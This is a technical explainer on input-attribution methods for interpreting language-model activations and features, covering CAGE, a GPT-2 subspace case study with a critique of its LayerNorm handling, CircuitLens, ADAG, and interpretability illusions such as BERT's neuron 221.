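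Walker and Ewetz compared the variants on 100 questions that require several steps of reasoning. Each number below is the area under the curve of the answer's probability as the highest-scoring sentences are removed, so lower is better.

| Underlying scores and model | No tracing | CAGE | Without normalization | Negative scores kept too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence removal, Qwen 3 8B | 0.241 | 0.186 | 0.212 | 0.214 |
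| Sentence removal, Qwen 3 14B | 0.179 | 0.139 | 0.183 | 0.180 |
| Attention × integrated gradients, Qwen 3 8B | 0.364 | 0.351 | 0.346 | 0.354 |

With sentence removal, normalization clearly helped, and on the larger model tracing was useless without it. In the last row, normalization made results slightly worse, but the difference is tiny compared with the variation between questions.

Normalization also hides how small the original scores were. Scores of 0.02 and 0.01 become 0.67 and 0.33, so a step that hardly depended on the context looks fully determined by it. Replacing negative scores with zero removes any token that was lowering the target.

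CAGE does not solve the problem of the comma inside a prompt, because only generated tokens have incoming scores. Extending the table to every token wouldn't be enough, because its rows explain why the model predicted each token, and the reasons for predicting a comma may have little to do with the information the model later stores there. Methods that trace contributions down to the embeddings are the better choice for explaining an activation in a given text.

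### When the model wrote part of the text

In conversations and long answers, many of the tokens before an activation are the model's own words, and these can receive a large part of the score. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured this for predicted tokens. OLMoE, a small mixture-of-experts model, answered 120 short factual questions, and Nguyen scored the tokens of each answer with integrated gradients. The scores, counted by absolute value, went to these parts of the text on average:

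| Part of the text | Share |
|---|---|
| Chat-template tokens, including BOS | 36% |
| The model's own earlier words | 29% |
| The question | 25% |
| The system prompt | 10% |

The answers had at most 16 tokens, so the model's own words could take up a larger share in longer ones.

Such scores measure a real effect. When a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the words "Le chien est" do help it predict "noir". But it is a mistake to conclude that the prompt mattered little, which Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. Nguyen's example is a summary that contains an invented fact. The preceding words of the summary get most of the attribution, so someone looking for the cause of the error might rule out the source document. However, the scores cover only the last step, and a passage in the document may have led the model to write those preceding words.

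Nguyen fixes this by holding the model's own words constant and scoring only the prompt. With integrated gradients, the baseline also uses the real embeddings of those words, so they don't change along the path. In the translation, the attribution for "noir" then concentrates on "black".

The choice also changes which prompt tokens rank highest. The rankings with and without the fixed words had a rank correlation of 0.63 and shared just over half of their top five tokens. Some of this difference may come from instability in the scores, since switching only the target, from the predicted token's logit to its log-probability, gave an even lower correlation of 0.57. The scores also failed the completeness check on this model. Even with 200 steps, the median error was 47% of the change in the target, mostly because the model switched between its expert sub-networks along the path. In a deletion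 test, the scores' ranking still beat random order for 91% of the targets.

Holding words fixed also blocks any influence the prompt had through those words. In the example with the cups, fixing "3 × 4 = 12" would leave the two cups given away as the only visible influence from the prompt. For an activation inside the model's answer, an analyst can instead first find the driving tokens in the whole text, including the model's own words. The analyst can then trace each important word the model wrote back to the parts of the prompt that led the model to write it, as CAGE does.

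### The cost of long texts

Computing resources also limit which methods an analyst can use on long texts. The table compares a text of 128 tokens with one of 8,192, for a model with 4,096 numbers per vector and two bytes per number.

| Method | Cost | 128 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation | Backward passes | 1 | 1 |
| Single removal | Runs of the model | 129 | 8,193 |
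| DePass | Memory per layer | 0.13 GB | 550 GB |

A text 64 times as long requires about 64 times as many removal runs, and each run processes 64 times as many tokens. The total computation therefore grows by a factor of at least 4,000.

The memory figure for DePass comes from splitting each of the $N$ vectors into $N$ parts with $D$ numbers each, which makes $N \times N \times D$ numbers per layer. Hong and colleagues describe the extra computation as minimal, but memory grows with the square of the length. No token can affect earlier positions, so software that leaves later tokens out of the softmax needs to store only about half of the parts, or 275 GB. If the 8,192-token text has 300 sentences, treating each sentence as one part reduces the memory to about 20 GB per layer, but the softmax rule then gives somewhat different scores.

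Another way to save computation is to cut the text into windows. Pramanik and colleagues tested this with HETA, which scores token $i$ as

$$M_i\,(0.5\,S_i + 0.5\,I_i)$$

$M_i$ is a form of attention rollout that accounts for the lengths of the value vectors, and $I_i$ measures how much masking the token changes the model's prediction. $S_i$ measures the second derivatives with respect to the token's embedding, which can reveal an effect even where the first derivative is zero. The windows had 512 tokens and overlapped by half. The faithfulness score below is the average fall in the prediction as the highest-scoring tokens are removed.

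| Version, on texts of 2,048 tokens | Seconds per 1,000 texts | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Full HETA | 1,230 | 0.58 |
| With windows | 690 | 0.54 |
| With windows and approximate second derivatives | 580 | 0.55 |

Using windows reduced the time by 44% and the score by 0.04. In a separate comparison on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the score fell by the same amount, from 0.60 to 0.56. The times are informative only as ratios, though. Full HETA took about 1.3 seconds per text on one graphics card in the GPT-J comparison. That time can't include a separate run for every token, because masking 2,048 tokens one at a time would take minutes.

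Windowing can fail completely on some texts even when the average loss is small. Two tokens more than 511 positions apart never share a window, so a heading 600 tokens back gets no score, however much the activation depends on it. With this overlap, two tokens are certain to share a window only if they are at most 256 positions apart. Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that windows may miss rare long-range interactions, and an analyst studying a feature with long-range dependence may be looking for exactly those interactions.

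Cutting the text can also change the activation. If the feature needs the heading, it may be weak or inactive in the window, and the scores then apply to a different activation value from the one the analyst wanted to explain. The first token of a window may also become an attention sink in place of BOS. The analyst can check for a change by running the model on the window alone and comparing the activation with its value in the full text. If it has fallen, something outside the window matters, and the analyst can narrow down where it is by removing whole paragraphs from the full text before scoring single tokens.

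## A case study in GPT-2: attributing what a subspace encodes

Huang and Hahn wanted to know what GPT-2 Small stores in different parts of a single activation vector. They split the vector into subspaces, searched a large collection of texts for activations that were similar in one subspace, and looked for what those texts had in common. When the common element could be anywhere in a long text, they used input attribution to find it. They published the attribution method in detail and warned that it often worked poorly, so readers can work out where it may have gone wrong.

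### Learning the subspaces

Neighbor distance minimization (NDM), the method used to split the vector, relies on the fact that many properties of a text can take only one value at a time. For example, the previous word can be "under" or "the", but not both. If a subspace holds only the previous word, all activations that follow "under" land close together in it. If it also holds the position, an activation has a close neighbor only where another text has the same previous word at about the same position, which is much rarer. Distances between neighbors are therefore smallest when each subspace holds a single property.

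1. A rotation matrix turns the activation, a vector of 768 numbers, and the program cuts the result into 24 blocks of 32.
2. For each activation and block, the program finds the nearest neighbour among about 410,000 other activations.
3. It adjusts the rotation to shorten the average distance to these neighbours.
4. Every 8,000 steps, it estimates how much each block reveals about each other block (their mutual information). It merges the pairs that share too much, and stops when no such pairs remain.

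After the fifth of the model's twelve layers, this produced 11 subspaces with 32 to 128 dimensions each.

To check the result, Huang and Hahn used mechanisms that earlier researchers had identified in GPT-2 Small. They replaced the content of one subspace with its content from a different prompt and measured how much the output changed. In the test for previous-word information, one subspace had an effect of 3.60 and no other had an effect above 0.03. They summarized five such tests with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 if a single subspace has the entire effect. NDM averaged 0.71, compared with 0.21 for a random rotation and 0.56 for subspaces built from clusters of sparse autoencoder features. They chose NDM's settings using these same tests, which inflates the 0.71, but 22 of the 24 settings scored above 0.56.

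### Searching for a preimage

The next step was to find out what each subspace holds. *InversionView* defines the preimage of a query activation $z^q$ as

$$\{x : D(f(x), z^q) \le \epsilon\}$$

where $f(x)$ is the activation that text $x$ produces, $D$ is a distance and $\epsilon$ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. If all these texts look the same to the rest of the model, the activation can only contain information that they share.

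One of the paper's examples is a small transformer that counts how often a letter occurs in a string. After the first MLP, the preimage of one activation contained only strings with exactly three "g"s. One attention layer later, the preimage also contained strings with three "c"s or three "m"s, so the activation still encoded the count but little about which letter it was.

*InversionView* trains a second model to generate candidate texts from an activation, then runs each candidate through the original model to check how close its activation is to the original one. Huang and Hahn used a simpler lookup. They ran GPT-2 Small on 2,000 texts from a general collection and 2,000 short prompts written for the circuit tests, and stored 1,178,970 activations for each of four layers. For each query activation, they retrieved the stored activations whose cosine similarity to it within one subspace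 was above a threshold, usually 0.85. The lookup can only find texts among these 4,000 inputs, and for some queries they had to lower the threshold to 0.7 to get enough examples.

The search works better in a subspace than in the whole activation space. In the whole space, a text has to match the query in every property at once, such as having the same word at the same position, and few texts do. The subspaces with the largest values would also dominate the cosine similarity.

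### Four readings of one "a"

Huang and Hahn's main example is the word "a" in the phrase "under a different licence". After the fifth layer, its activation had a different preimage in each of these four subspaces:

| Subspace | Dimensions | What the retrieved texts share | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96 | The current token is "a" | At the activating token |
| 6 | 64 | The previous word is "under" | One token back |
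| 7 | 32 | The position is about 118 | In the position number |
| 8 | 32 | The topic is a licence or permission | Anywhere earlier in the text |

The subspaces encoded the same kinds of information at the neighbouring words. At "different", for instance, subspace 6 encoded "a" and subspace 7 encoded a position of about 119.

A reader can check the first three properties at a glance, but the words that reveal the topic can be anywhere in the text. The general texts average more than 500 tokens, and the figures show only the last few words before the activating token. Texts about licences also tend to share legal vocabulary and a formal style, and the search alone can't show whether the subspace responds to the topic, the vocabulary or the style. Attribution could help by identifying the words that make the activation similar to the query.

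Subspace 4 poses a similar problem. It encodes that a fairly uncommon word has already appeared in the text. In one example, the word was "water". Its earlier mentions were outside the printed excerpt, so Huang and Hahn had to check the entire preceding text to confirm the pattern.

The search failed for two of the 11 subspaces. In subspace 9, almost all activations point in a similar direction whatever the text, so nearly all of them count as similar. Their lengths vary a lot, but cosine similarity ignores length. Such subspaces can still be important. Four layers later, a subspace with the same pattern had the largest effect in one of the circuit tests.

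### The attribution recipe

Huang and Hahn used integrated gradients with attention frozen. Let $e_i$ be token $i$'s input vector, which in GPT-2 is its token embedding plus its position embedding.

1. They multiplied all the $e_i$ by $\alpha = 0.1$, then by 0.2, and so on up to 1.0.
2. They ran the model on each of these ten versions up to the chosen layer, holding every attention weight at its value for the original text.
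3. They projected the resulting activation into the subspace and computed its cosine similarity to the query activation. This similarity, $f$, is the target.
4. They averaged the ten gradients of $f$ and multiplied the average by the token's vector:

$$s_i = e_i \cdot \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} \nabla_{e_i} f\!\left(\tfrac{k}{10}\,e\right)$$

5. They divided each score by the sum of all the scores in the text, so that the final scores add up to 1.

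This target requires averaging over several values of $\alpha$. The cosine similarity reaches its maximum of 1 on the text that supplied the query activation, so every derivative at $\alpha = 1$ is zero. Plain gradient times input would therefore give every token a score of zero.

Huang and Hahn froze attention because the scores looked more plausible that way. With attention frozen, the match that directs a head gets no credit, as in the "Mara Voss" example.

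Unfreezing attention would not necessarily help with repeated words. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, show why. If $z_j$ is the match score for position $j$, $a_j$ its attention weight and $g_j$ the derivative of the target with respect to that weight, then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = a_j \sum_{k} a_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

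Suppose a head divides its attention between two mentions of "water" and copies the same content from each. Then $g_j$ equals $g_k$, and both derivatives are zero. Lowering one match score only shifts attention to the other mention, although lowering both would change the result.

### What the scores looked like

Huang and Hahn displayed the scores as coloured highlights in a web application. The scores were usually spread so evenly over the text that the highlights were invisible, so they added an option to scale up the scores. They multiplied the scores by about 10 in one figure and by 20 in another. They also write that "the scores are usually too concentrated at the most recent token" and tell readers to use them cautiously.

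These two descriptions can both be true of the same text, though they seem to conflict. If the last of 500 tokens scores 0.3 and the others share the remaining 0.7 equally, each of the others scores about 0.0014, so the last token stands out and the rest are too faint to see.

Huang and Hahn judged the scores by eye. They don't report replacing the high-scoring tokens to see whether the similarity fell, so we can't be certain that the scores were wrong. The scores should concentrate somewhat on the activating token anyway, because that token has a direct path to the activation.

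### How normalization could remove credit from earlier tokens

The recipe may also exaggerate this concentration. The explanation that follows is an inference from the published description, and Huang and Hahn don't propose it themselves. They describe freezing the attention weights but mention no freezing of LayerNorm. If LayerNorm stayed active, it would cancel almost all the scaling before the first attention block could read the embeddings. After that block, the residual stream at the activating token $t$ would be

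$$\alpha e_t + \sum_j a_{tj}\,\mathrm{LN}(\alpha e_j)\,W_{OV} \;\approx\; \alpha e_t + w$$

where $w$ is nearly the same for all ten values of $\alpha$. The token's own vector grows along the path, but the material from other tokens is there from the start. Integrated gradients therefore gives the other tokens almost no credit for $w$.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, give a formula for how much of the total score survives when gradient times input passes backwards through LayerNorm:

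$$\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is LayerNorm's small constant, $10^{-5}$ in GPT-2. If the entries of an embedding have a standard deviation of 0.15, only 0.04% survives at $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the variance is a hundred times smaller and about 4% survives. Over the whole path, the ten-step sum captures about 5% of the change in the first attention block's input. Most of the other 95% occurs before the first step.

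In effect, the baseline would be a text from which the first attention block had already collected information, rather than an empty text, so the scores would measure only what the embeddings add after that block.

Earlier tokens would still get some credit, because each token's vector also stays in the residual stream at its own position, where attention heads in later layers can read it. The loss of credit should therefore be largest for properties that the first layer gathers. Topic is probably one of them, since the topic-sensitive neurons Gibson found in GPT-2 Small are in that layer.

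Here is an invented example with a two-dimensional subspace just after the first attention block. The activating token's own vector contributes $(0, 3)$, and earlier words about licences contribute $(4, 0)$ through attention. The activation is $(4, 3)$, which is also the query, so the similarity is 1. It would fall to 0.8 without the activating token's contribution and to 0.6 without the earlier words', so the earlier words matter more. But with LayerNorm active, the path starts with the earlier words' $(4, 0)$ already in place and a similarity of 0.8. The remaining 0.2 is attributed entirely to the activating token. Dividing the scores by their sum gives the activating token 1 and the earlier words 0.

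Experiments on model outputs suggest that freezing LayerNorm matters more than freezing attention. Ali and colleagues restored the words of a text in order of their scores and measured how quickly the model recovered the correct answer. On sentences from film reviews, gradient times input scored 0.847 with nothing frozen, 0.855 with attention frozen, 0.907 with LayerNorm frozen, and 0.908 with both frozen. Freezing only LayerNorm beat freezing only attention on all nine datasets.

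Edin and colleagues got more mixed results. When they stopped freezing normalization in their method, comprehensiveness on a set of yes-or-no questions fell from 0.69 to 0.36 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. For Qwen 2.5 3B, comprehensiveness stayed the same on one dataset and rose on the other five, but sufficiency got worse on five of the six. Neither study used a cosine target inside the model, so the results make the explanation plausible but don't confirm it.

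### Dividing by the sum

Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their ratios, so this step can't have caused either the even spread or the concentration. It can make scores misleading when positive and negative ones nearly cancel, though. Suppose three tokens have these raw scores in two texts:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A, raw | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.31 | 0.04 |
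| Text A, divided by the sum | 7.5 | 1.25 | −7.75 | 1 |
| Text B, raw | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.39 | −0.04 |
| Text B, divided by the sum | −7.5 | −1.25 | 9.75 | 1 |

The first two tokens have the same raw scores in both texts, but in text B they appear to lower the similarity.

By completeness, the sum is approximately the text's similarity to the query minus the similarity near the start of the path. The sum can be close to zero if the activation already resembles the query near the start. This could easily happen in a subspace like number 9, where almost all activations point the same way. A text whose similarity starts at 0.90 and ends at 0.86 would have a negative sum, and all its signs would flip.

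Dividing the scores by their sum also makes the completeness check impossible, because the results always add up to 1. Dividing by the largest absolute score instead would make the highlights visible without changing any signs, and printing the raw sum next to the text would let readers still do the check.

### An experiment to test the explanation

A quick check is to compare the output of the first attention block at $\alpha = 0.1$ and at $\alpha = 1$. If the two are nearly identical, LayerNorm was active, which would confirm the premise but not show that LayerNorm caused the concentration.

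Simply freezing LayerNorm and repeating the recipe could give a misleading answer, because cosine similarity also ignores length. With attention and LayerNorm both frozen, much of the model becomes linear, so scaling the embeddings mostly changes the length of the activation and hardly changes its direction. The similarity then barely changes along the path, and the sum of the scores is close to zero. To avoid this, the experimenter can also hold the activation's length in the cosine formula at its original value. The invented example gives:

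| Target | LayerNorm | Activating token | Earlier words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | active | 0.20 | 0 |
| Cosine similarity | frozen | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine with fixed length | active | 0.36 | 0 |
| Cosine with fixed length | frozen | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| *Fall in similarity after removal* | | *0.20* | *0.40* |

Only the version with both changes gives the earlier words more credit than the activating token, as removal does. Its scores also add up to the similarity itself.

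The experimenter would compute all four versions for the same query activations, such as the 50 random ones that Huang and Hahn published scores for. For each version, they would replace the five highest-scoring earlier tokens with other plausible words, run the model with attention and LayerNorm active, and measure how far the similarity falls. As a control, they would replace five random earlier tokens. If the explanation is right, freezing LayerNorm with the fixed-length target should move credit to earlier tokens, and replacing those tokens should lower the similarity more than replacing the ones the original recipe ranks highest. The improvement should be larger for the topic subspace than for the current-token subspace.

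A GPT-2 model without LayerNorm would provide another control. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) extends the removal of LayerNorm to GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. The experimenter would have to learn new subspaces for a model without LayerNorm, because its activations may differ from the original's. If the fixed-length scores concentrated just as strongly on the activating token, LayerNorm could not be the main cause, and the direct path from that token would be the more likely explanation.

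## Finding what many activating texts share

Huang and Hahn's search gave them texts whose activations matched in one subspace, but they still had to work out what the texts had in common. Scores from one text are rarely enough to tell. If "licence", "granted" and "under" score highest in a text, the feature could respond to licences, to legal language in general or to the phrase "granted under". Scores from many texts can narrow down the possibilities, but the analyst needs a way to combine them.

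The simplest way to find what the texts share is to list the highest-scoring tokens in each one and count which recur. This works when the same word drives the feature each time, but not when different words with similar meanings do. It also fails when the feature has several unrelated meanings, because no word then recurs in most of the texts. Researchers have therefore tried grouping the texts first and looking for a common element within each group.

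### Sorting images by what activated a neuron

The idea comes from work on image classifiers. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) introduced a version of relevance propagation that passes relevance backwards through only one chosen internal channel. The map it produces shows which part of the image the channel responded to. For a picture of a dog, the method can show that "fur" mattered more to the prediction than "eye". A second method, Relevance Maximization, helps identify what a channel stands for by collecting the images in which the channel contributed most to the prediction, rather than those in which it was most active.

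Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, used attribution to split neurons with several meanings. For each of a neuron's 100 most activating images, they calculated how much every neuron in the layer below had contributed:

$$R_i = A_i\,\frac{\partial A}{\partial A_i}$$

Here $A$ is the activation of the neuron being explained, and $A_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in the layer below. This is gradient times input, with the lower layer's activations as the input. Each image gets a list of these contributions, and k-means, a standard clustering method, sorts the lists into a fixed number of groups. For one neuron, this separated images of hairy dogs from images of mazes.

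Sorting the images by the neurons' activations, without attribution, gave less coherent groups. Dreyer and colleagues illustrate why with a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon. Two such images can have very different activations if only one contains a boat, because activations reflect everything in the picture, while contributions reflect only what the neuron used. But k-means always produces as many groups as the analyst requests, even for a neuron with a single meaning, so two groups are not evidence of two meanings until someone has looked at the images.

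### Sorting texts with CircuitLens

Golimblevskaia and colleagues apply the same idea to transcoder features in their method CircuitLens.

1. The program samples 100 activations of the feature from its whole range. It divides the activations into 20 bins by size and gives each one a weight of $1/n^{0.9}$, where $n$ is the number in its bin. A bin with 10,000 activations then gets only about twice as many picks as a bin with 10.
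2. For each text, it calculates how much every position contributed through every attention head. It keeps the tokens with unusually large contributions, along with those where the feature fires, and hides the rest.
3. It lists what contributed to the activation. The list contains earlier features and attention heads, and each head's entry includes how many tokens back it looked. The program drops entries that occur in too few of the texts.
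4. It compares every pair of texts by Jaccard similarity, the number of entries they share divided by the number that occur in either. If one text has three entries, another has four, and they share two, the similarity is 2/5 = 0.4.
5. DBSCAN, a clustering method that doesn't need the number of groups in advance, joins texts that have enough close neighbours. It leaves the others out as outliers.
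6. A language model describes each group from the unhidden tokens, then combines the descriptions into one.

After about 5 hours to record the activations, steps 1 to 5 take about 8 hours for 1,000 features on one graphics card.

Feature 619 in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the one that fired on people and things with no evident common theme, shows why step 2 matters. Its activating texts formed several groups, and what the activating tokens had in common within one group did not carry over to the others. Some invented sentences illustrate the problem:

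| Sentence | Feature fires on | Driving token |
|---|---|---|
| When Ruiz lost the vote, Ruiz resigned | second "Ruiz" | first "Ruiz" |
| The council finally sold this bridge | "bridge" | "this" |
| Of the two alloys, engineers prefer the latter metal | "metal" | "latter" |

In texts about subjects as different as a politician, a bridge and a metal, each driving token indicates that the text refers to something the reader can already identify. In the real texts, Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that this pattern held across the groups.

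Sorting also helps with features that have several meanings. In one group of texts, feature 612 in layer 21 fires on words such as "and", "our", "in" and "the" in anatomical contexts, where it helps to produce the names of body parts, such as "knee" after "flexion in". In a second group, the contributing features respond to dashes and to expressions like "first-in-first-out". An analyst who reads only the top excerpts will probably describe only the meaning that dominates them.

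CircuitLens is less suited to long-range dependence. It splits its data into single sentences, so a driving token in an earlier sentence never appears. Longer texts would cause a different problem, because the entries for attention heads include the distance between tokens. If the same head copies "coffee" from 40 tokens back in one text and from 57 back in another, the two entries don't match, and step 3 might drop both as too rare. The scores also belong to positions in a middle layer, where a comma can already contain information from the words before it.

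### How many groups a feature has

The average number of groups per feature varied by layer:

| Layer of Gemma-2-2B | Groups per feature |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 |
| 7 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 2.8 |
| 21 | 2.95 |

Features in layer 0 depend mostly on single tokens, so their texts form one group. The higher group counts reflect features with several meanings, but also the settings of the clustering method. For example, one feature fires on colour words, mostly in descriptions of clothing. Its texts formed a single group under a loose threshold, but the stricter threshold that the researchers normally used split them into white clothes and green or black containers, with a grey mouse and some white flowers as outliers. The single group describes the feature better, so the number of groups can exceed the number of meanings.

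Errors can also merge texts that don't belong together. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that three features they could not interpret were among the contributors for most texts. Suppose two unrelated texts each have three contributors of their own, plus these three. Their similarity is 3/9 = 0.33 instead of 0. If distance is one minus similarity, DBSCAN with the usual threshold of 0.7 would treat the two texts as neighbours, because their similarity is at least 0.3. Step 3 removes only entries that are too rare. An analyst could also remove those that turn up for nearly every feature.

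### Do the descriptions improve?

Golimblevskaia and colleagues used a language model to help score the descriptions. Clarity measures whether the model can use a description to write new texts that activate the feature. Responsiveness measures whether the feature fires more strongly on real texts that fit the description, and purity measures whether it fires only on those texts.

They compared CircuitLens with two baselines that use only activations. MaxAct* shows the explaining model 15 highly activating excerpts with the activating tokens marked. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, publishes descriptions that come from a similar procedure. These are averages over ten layers of Gemma-2-2B:

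| Method | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLens, top activations from 2.3 billion tokens | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| MaxAct*, same data | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| CircuitLens, whole range from 24 million tokens | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

With the same data, CircuitLens gave much clearer descriptions than MaxAct*. Purity was only slightly higher overall, and it was lower in five of the ten layers. In layer 12, where features depend most on context, clarity rose from 0.17 to 0.27, which is still a poor score.

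The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from attribution, because CircuitLens also sorts the texts into groups, describes each group separately and gives the explaining model different instructions. Running the same procedure with full sentences instead of masked ones would isolate the effect of attribution.

Nor does it show whether sampling from the whole range helps. The version that did so also had about a hundredth of the data, and its responsiveness and purity were well below the baselines'. (EleutherAI's earlier comparison did favour sampling across all activating excerpts.)

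### Describing features without any texts

A companion method, WeightLens, doesn't require choosing texts. It compares a feature's encoder direction with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary and keeps the tokens that match unusually well. It also adds the tokens that activate earlier features whose output matches the encoder direction. Finally, it runs the model on each candidate token by itself and discards those that don't activate the feature.

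The second source of candidates is necessary. For a feature in layer 20 that fires on "all", the best direct matches were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activated it. The feature gets much of its input from a layer 18 feature that does match "all" directly.

WeightLens descriptions were clearer than MaxAct*'s on average (0.63 against 0.50) but less pure (0.54 against 0.67), because the method rejects any token that needs context to activate the feature. For example, one feature fires on Python code that draws plots. WeightLens found that an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted" feeds into it, but rejected those words because they didn't activate the later feature on their own. The only token it kept was "receptor", which comes from a quite different context. WeightLens is most useful as a supplement, because it can find activating tokens that are missing from a small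 collection of texts.

### Grouping neurons by their profiles

CircuitLens compares many texts for one feature. *ADAG*, in contrast, compares many neurons on the same texts, in order to find those that do the same job. Arora and colleagues start from the two profiles they compute for each neuron, its input attribution and its output contribution. In text $c$, let $a_c$ be the cosine similarity between two neurons' input profiles and $b_c$ the similarity between their output profiles, with negative values set to zero. The neurons' overall similarity is

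$$S = \text{average over texts of } \frac{2\,a_c\,b_c}{a_c + b_c}$$

The average covers only texts where both neurons matter enough to appear in the attribution graph.

The fraction is the harmonic mean of $a$ and $b$, which is high only if both similarities are high. If two neurons respond to the same words ($a = 0.9$) but have almost unrelated effects on the output ($b = 0.1$), the harmonic mean is 0.18, whereas the ordinary average is 0.5. Spectral clustering then uses the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from these similarities to place similar neurons close together, and k-means divides them into groups.

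With the harmonic mean and 64 groups, almost no pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output. When the researchers instead joined the two profiles end to end and applied k-means directly, with the same number of groups, 10.3% of pairs did.

To describe a group, Arora and colleagues average its profiles and give them to an explaining model, which writes several candidate descriptions. A second model, the simulator, gets only a description and the plain texts, and predicts the scores from them. They rate each description by the correlation between the predicted and actual scores.

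They tested this on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", using eight groups of neurons that people had already identified in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. An expert and the explaining model both wrote descriptions from the same information. Half of the groups appear here:

| Group | Input, human | Input, model | Output, human | Output, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.925 | 0.871 | 0.951 | 0.997 |
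| Dallas | 0.784 | 0.941 | 0.610 | 0.946 |
| State | 0.933 | 0.981 | 0.477 | 0.810 |
| Say Austin | 0.665 | 0.437 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Mean of all eight | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The model did about as well as the expert at describing what activates a group, and clearly better at describing its effects. But the model's score is the best of 20 attempts, picked by the same simulator that does the scoring. In a related test, Arora and colleagues found that 20 attempts gave substantially better scores than five, so some of the model's advantage probably comes from having more attempts.

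They then ran the whole procedure without human help and switched off one group at a time. The model normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Without a group labelled "Dallas Texas", this fell to 52.7%, and without a group for the first word of a capital city, the model answered "Texas". These effects fit the labels, but only three of the 25 groups they tested on this question brought the probability of "Austin" below 90%, so a plausible label doesn't mean that the group matters for the answer.

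### Patterns that change with the texts

Even if every score is right, what a set of texts has in common may reflect the choice of texts rather than what the feature responds to. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found an example in BERT's last layer, described in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They recorded the activation of neuron 221 at a special token whose vector can represent the whole sentence, and collected the sentences that activated it most from several datasets.

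| Dataset | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | They report an event and begin with a date |
| Novels | Someone takes an object out of a bag, pocket or coat |

Across four datasets, the neurons had 2.5 different patterns on average. A description based on only one of these datasets would have been convincing but wrong.

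Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by the geometry of the activations. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences that lie furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours, and neighbours resemble each other. Random directions should then look as meaningful as neurons, and they did. Two annotators judged sets of ten sentences. They knew which dataset each set came from, but not whether its sentences were top sentences or random ones:

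| Source of the ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences of a neuron | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences of a random direction | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% |

Attribution might not have prevented the mistake of assuming that only "song" and "meaning" raise neuron 221's value, because those words may really have raised it in the Quora questions. Comparing the tokens that drive the neuron across several collections is a better safeguard. If a description from one collection fails to predict activations in another, it is incomplete or wrong.

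A collection can also contain no text that activates a given feature. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested 1,850 sparse autoencoder features of Gemma-2-2B that had never fired on the texts in Neuronpedia's collection. They built new inputs from the tokens that each feature makes more or less likely. These inputs activated 62% of the features in the residual stream and 9.1% of those in the MLP layers. Usually a single token after BOS was enough.

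### Patterns in noise

Anyone who describes features risks seeing patterns in unrelated text. In the last row of the annotators' results, at least one annotator saw a pattern in 52% of the sets of random sentences. Language models that write descriptions may do the same, especially when their instructions ask for a common theme. Golimblevskaia and colleagues allow their explaining model to answer "No concept found", but they don't report how often it gives that answer on meaningless input.

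One control is to shuffle the scores among the tokens of each text. If the explaining model's descriptions are just as good with shuffled scores, they come from the texts and not from the attribution. Another is to repeat the procedure for random directions, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did.

### Errors that repeat in every text

Using more texts reduces errors that vary from one text to the next, but not errors that occur in all of them. In the "Mara Voss" example, freezing attention gave "Voss" all the credit and the two occurrences of "Mara" none, although all three were necessary. If an analyst applied the same method to 100 texts in which a feature responds to repeated first names, the surname would score highest in all of them. The obvious description would then be "surnames", and adding another 100 texts would only make the analyst more confident in that wrong description.

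Removing or replacing tokens in a few of the texts can reveal this kind of error. If changing the first "Mara" to "Anna" stops the feature from activating, the description is wrong.

Tokens that score highly for almost every feature are easier to deal with, because the analyst can compare the feature with others in the same layer. Here is an invented example:

| Token | Texts where it scores highly for this feature | Average for other features |
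|---|---|---|
| BOS | 97% | 96% |
| Comma | 62% | 60% |
| "licence" | 35% | 1% |

By raw counts, "licence" comes last. But it is the only token that distinguishes this feature from the others.

### Words that occur together

In ordinary text, "cup of" nearly always precedes a drink. Someone who reads the excerpts for a feature that responds to "cup of" will see coffee, tea and wine, and may conclude that the feature responds to drinks. Attribution can show that it responds to "cup of" and not to the names of the drinks.

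Comparing the driving tokens from many texts can't separate properties that occur together in a single word. If the tokens are "drank", "sipped" and "swallowed", the feature might respond to drinking, to the past tense or to both. To find out which, the analyst has to write texts that have only one of these properties, such as "will drink" and "walked". Ronge and colleagues did this when they tried "cup of poison".

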